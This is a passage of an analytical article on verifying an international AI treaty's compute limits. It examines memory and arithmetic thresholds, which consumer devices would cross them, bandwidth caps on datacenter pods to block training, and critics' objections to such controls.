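Memory capacity is a stronger limit than link speed. Software can reduce communication between sites, but each site still needs room for a full copy of the model unless several sites share one. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB can hold the weights, gradients and optimiser data of an 80-billion-parameter model. Training that model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly below the treaty's ban threshold.

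The arithmetic threshold did not limit the size of the model in this way, because chips with the same arithmetic speed can have very different amounts of memory. Sixteen H200s have the same arithmetic speed as 16 H100s but more memory, 2,256 GB in total. Under the new definition, ten H200s are enough to form a covered cluster.

To train a larger model, a developer would have to split each copy across several sites, which requires far more communication. The Pluralis-8B run split its model this way using strong compression, but at a much smaller scale than the largest training runs.

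The definition's memory limit does not count computers' ordinary memory, where participants in both the Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B runs kept some training data. The 80-billion-parameter figure is therefore a rough guide to what a site could train.

Doubling the cost would probably not stop a government determined to break the treaty. The larger number of sites may matter more, because it gives other countries more chances to notice. MIRI expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one. Any of those technicians could report the network, and the treaty would protect and reward them. The United States and China could also inspect suspicious sites at short notice.

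### Which consumer devices would cross the limits

Scher and colleagues argue that hobbyists would not exceed the arithmetic threshold by accident, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards also reach the threshold, and they cost about $76,000 at their launch price.

The table shows how many of each device it would take to exceed each limit. The arithmetic column uses TPP, and the laptop row counts only the NPU.

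| Device | Memory (GB) | Devices needed to exceed 16 H100-equivalents | Devices needed to exceed 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 3090 | 24 | 112 | 54 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 | 32 | 14 |
| DGX Spark | 128 | 127 | 11 |
| Apple M5 Ultra desktop | 512 | – | 3 |
| Laptop with a 40-trillion-operation NPU | 16 | 793 | 81 |

The memory limit makes no difference to recent gaming cards, because they reach the arithmetic limit first. It roughly halves the number of RTX 3090s that an owner can keep in one cluster. It affects computers with a large shared memory much more. Three Apple desktops would exceed it, although they are far too slow to train a large model.

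Some small businesses own 38 gaming cards, though few households do. The definition counts chips in the same place even if nothing connects them, so a gaming café with 48 RTX 4090 computers would be a covered cluster. Read literally, the definition would also cover a shop with 38 RTX 5090s in boxes. The owners would have to register the chips and might have to move them to a larger datacenter and use them remotely. Moving them would be reasonable for a company that rents out computing power, but it would put a gaming café out of business.

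The new limit would also affect academic groups. One such group trained SPES-7B on 32 A800s, which count as only about 10 H100-equivalents. If each chip has 80 GB, as in the usual server version, together they have 2,560 GB of memory, twice the limit.

The 81 laptops are the strangest case, because many offices have that many. Whether they count depends on what "accelerator memory" means. A laptop's NPU shares its memory with the CPU, and the definition does not specify how to count shared memory. MIRI's announcement describes the limit as 1,280 GB of *high-bandwidth* memory, but the amended definition uses the broader term "accelerator memory".

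If the limit counted only HBM, none of the devices in the table would reach it, but neither would the gaming and workstation cards that trained Pluralis-8B. Counting all types of memory would include those cards, but also the office laptops. A regulator could exclude the laptops by ignoring slow devices, much as the 2023 export rule leaves out chips with a TPP below 1,600. At that threshold, the laptop's NPU, with a TPP of 320, would no longer count, but the DGX Spark, at about 2,000, still would.

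If the trends since 2018 continue, a single top gaming card would not exceed the arithmetic limit of 16 H100-equivalents until about 2043, or the memory limit of 1,280 GB until about 2047. A single Apple desktop would exceed the memory limit after its maximum memory doubles twice more. Two Rubin datacenter chips already exceed the arithmetic limit when measured by TPP. The treaty would let a technical body revise the thresholds, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

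### Letting chips run models but not train them

The treaty would allow registered datacenters to keep running existing models, so inspectors would need a way to tell whether the chips were training new ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests restricting the network inside the datacenter. Operators would divide the chips into groups called pods, with fast links within each pod and a very slow connection to everything outside. The slow connection could carry users' prompts and the model's answers, but not the data that pods need to exchange to train together.

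Their example uses pods of 128 H100s and the model Llama 3.1 405B. In ordinary data parallelism, each pod sends and receives a full set of 16-bit gradients, about 810 GB, at every step. Meta's training steps took about 6.2 seconds, so each pod would need

810 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction.

Text needs far less. Meta's 16-chip setup read prompts at about 5,000 tokens per second, which scales to 40,000 for 128 chips. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one:

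40,000 × 17 bits ≈ 85 KB/s.

The gradients therefore need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as the text. To allow for low-communication training, Scher and Thiergart assume that developers could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold.

| Traffic in or out of one pod | Bandwidth |
|---|---|
| Gradients at every step | 131 GB/s |
| Gradients after a 10,000-fold reduction | 13.1 MB/s |
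| Suggested limit (1 megabit per second) | 125 KB/s |
| Prompts for a model in use | 85 KB/s |

Even the reduced gradient traffic would take about 100 times too long at the suggested limit. The assumed reduction is also larger than the methods described earlier have achieved. SparseLoCo sends about 2,200 times less data than sharing 16-bit gradients at every step.

Pipeline parallelism is harder to block because the pods send values for each token instead of gradients for the whole model. In Llama 3.1 405B, those values take up about 15,000 times as many bits as the token, a much smaller ratio than for gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that even with a narrower model, which uses 5,000 numbers per token, the slow connection could carry the values for only 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the values 100-fold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower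 than Meta's training run.

A limit this low would also interfere with normal use, because loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that occasionally allows a fast connection, such as once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the model would load in about 16 seconds.

Pods could also exchange training updates at those moments, but at 6.2 seconds per step, they would train separately for about 28,000 steps between exchanges. That is far longer than the gaps in the DiLoCo tests, so training this way would probably be very inefficient.

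This approach protects privacy because inspectors could check the cables and switches, in person and with cameras, without seeing a company's code, data or model weights. They would also have to look for hidden radio equipment, since a wireless connection as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. They rate the whole approach as highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years to develop.

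The 1-megabit limit is meant as an illustration, and the estimate has several acknowledged problems. It scales up the text traffic from 16 chips to 128, although larger groups may work more efficiently and so need more bandwidth. Images and video need much more bandwidth than text. Under this limit, a 1 MB image would take 8 seconds to leave the pod. Future models might also pass much smaller values between pipeline stages.

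The limit would not stop a single pod from training a model. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s could do about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days, which is well within the range that needs approval under MIRI's treaty. Inspectors would need another way to detect those runs, or pods would have to be smaller.

Reinforcement learning is probably the most serious problem, because much of the work is generating answers. An inspector who sees only the amount of traffic would have trouble telling a pod that generates answers for training from one that serves users. The limit would still cause some delay, since the pod could receive new weights only when the switch allowed a fast connection. Generators are normally only a few updates behind the model being trained, so waiting 48 hours could make their answers much less useful.

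A country could also leave the agreement and switch its fast connections back on. Scher and Thiergart point out that this reversibility has a benefit, because governments could easily lift the restriction if large training runs became safe.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a more permanent version in 2024. Manufacturers would build chips to work as a "fixed set" whose members could communicate quickly only with each other. Inspectors would not have to keep checking the network, but the method would work only for new chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests selling chips in fixed sets as a condition of export. A buyer could then run models on them but would find it hard to combine many sets into a training cluster.

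### The case against networking limits

Some supporters of a pause in AI development doubt that limits on networking would stay effective. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a system that could halt large training runs worldwide. They list fixed sets and bandwidth limits as possible tools but call their long-term usefulness "increasingly questionable". They mainly cite Google DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed for distributed training about 100-fold with similar results. They also warn that a developer could split a training run into pieces that each obey the limit.

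Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore use networking limits only alongside tools that track or cap total computation. They consider memory and link speeds too complex and variable to be the main trigger for a pause, but useful for secondary checks.

This objection is stronger against MIRI's limit of 25 gigabits per second than against a limit of 1 megabit per second. A 100-fold reduction in traffic is enough to make training practical below the first limit, but not below the second, which is 25,000 times lower and already allows for a 10,000-fold reduction. But 1 megabit per second is far slower than an ordinary home connection, so a government could impose it only inside datacenters that it already inspects. Networking limits are therefore more useful for controlling known clusters than for finding hidden ones. For hidden clusters, MIRI's limits on arithmetic and memory are more useful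 because they apply to each site, whatever its connection.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues more broadly in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that AI is too closely tied to the rest of computing for governments to regulate it separately. Controlling it would mean controlling chips, networks, cloud services, data and software together, and no state has authority over all of them. Mueller warns that such controls could restrict free expression and competition and concentrate a great deal of power among those who enforce them.

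The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) applies this argument to proposals for a pause. An effective moratorium would need the cooperation of every government and every company in the computer industry, and some of them do not want to stop.

Supporters of controls on computing power reply that AI chips are easier to regulate than software. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that people can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, while chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could bring most other countries into an agreement by offering access to AI computing and imposing sanctions where necessary.

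To address the concern about overreach, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance* recommends that governments leave out small-scale computing altogether. High-end datacenter chips are a tiny part of chip production, and the centre considers them quite different from the graphics processor in a PlayStation 5 or a small academic cluster.

That distinction works well for arithmetic speed and HBM but less well for total memory. MIRI's limit would cover three large desktops and possibly an office full of laptops. Scher and colleagues count total capacity because they accept that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. This avoids classifying every chip, but it brings back Mueller's objection in practice, because a low enough capacity threshold covers ordinary computers.

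The concentrated supply chain also helps governments more in tracking new chips than in finding those already sold. MIRI's plan to catch secret training networks relies on governments locating a very large share of existing AI chips when the treaty begins. Large datacenters would be easy to find, but each site in a secret network would have fewer than 17 H100s, well below the size at which Scher and colleagues expect the search to become difficult.
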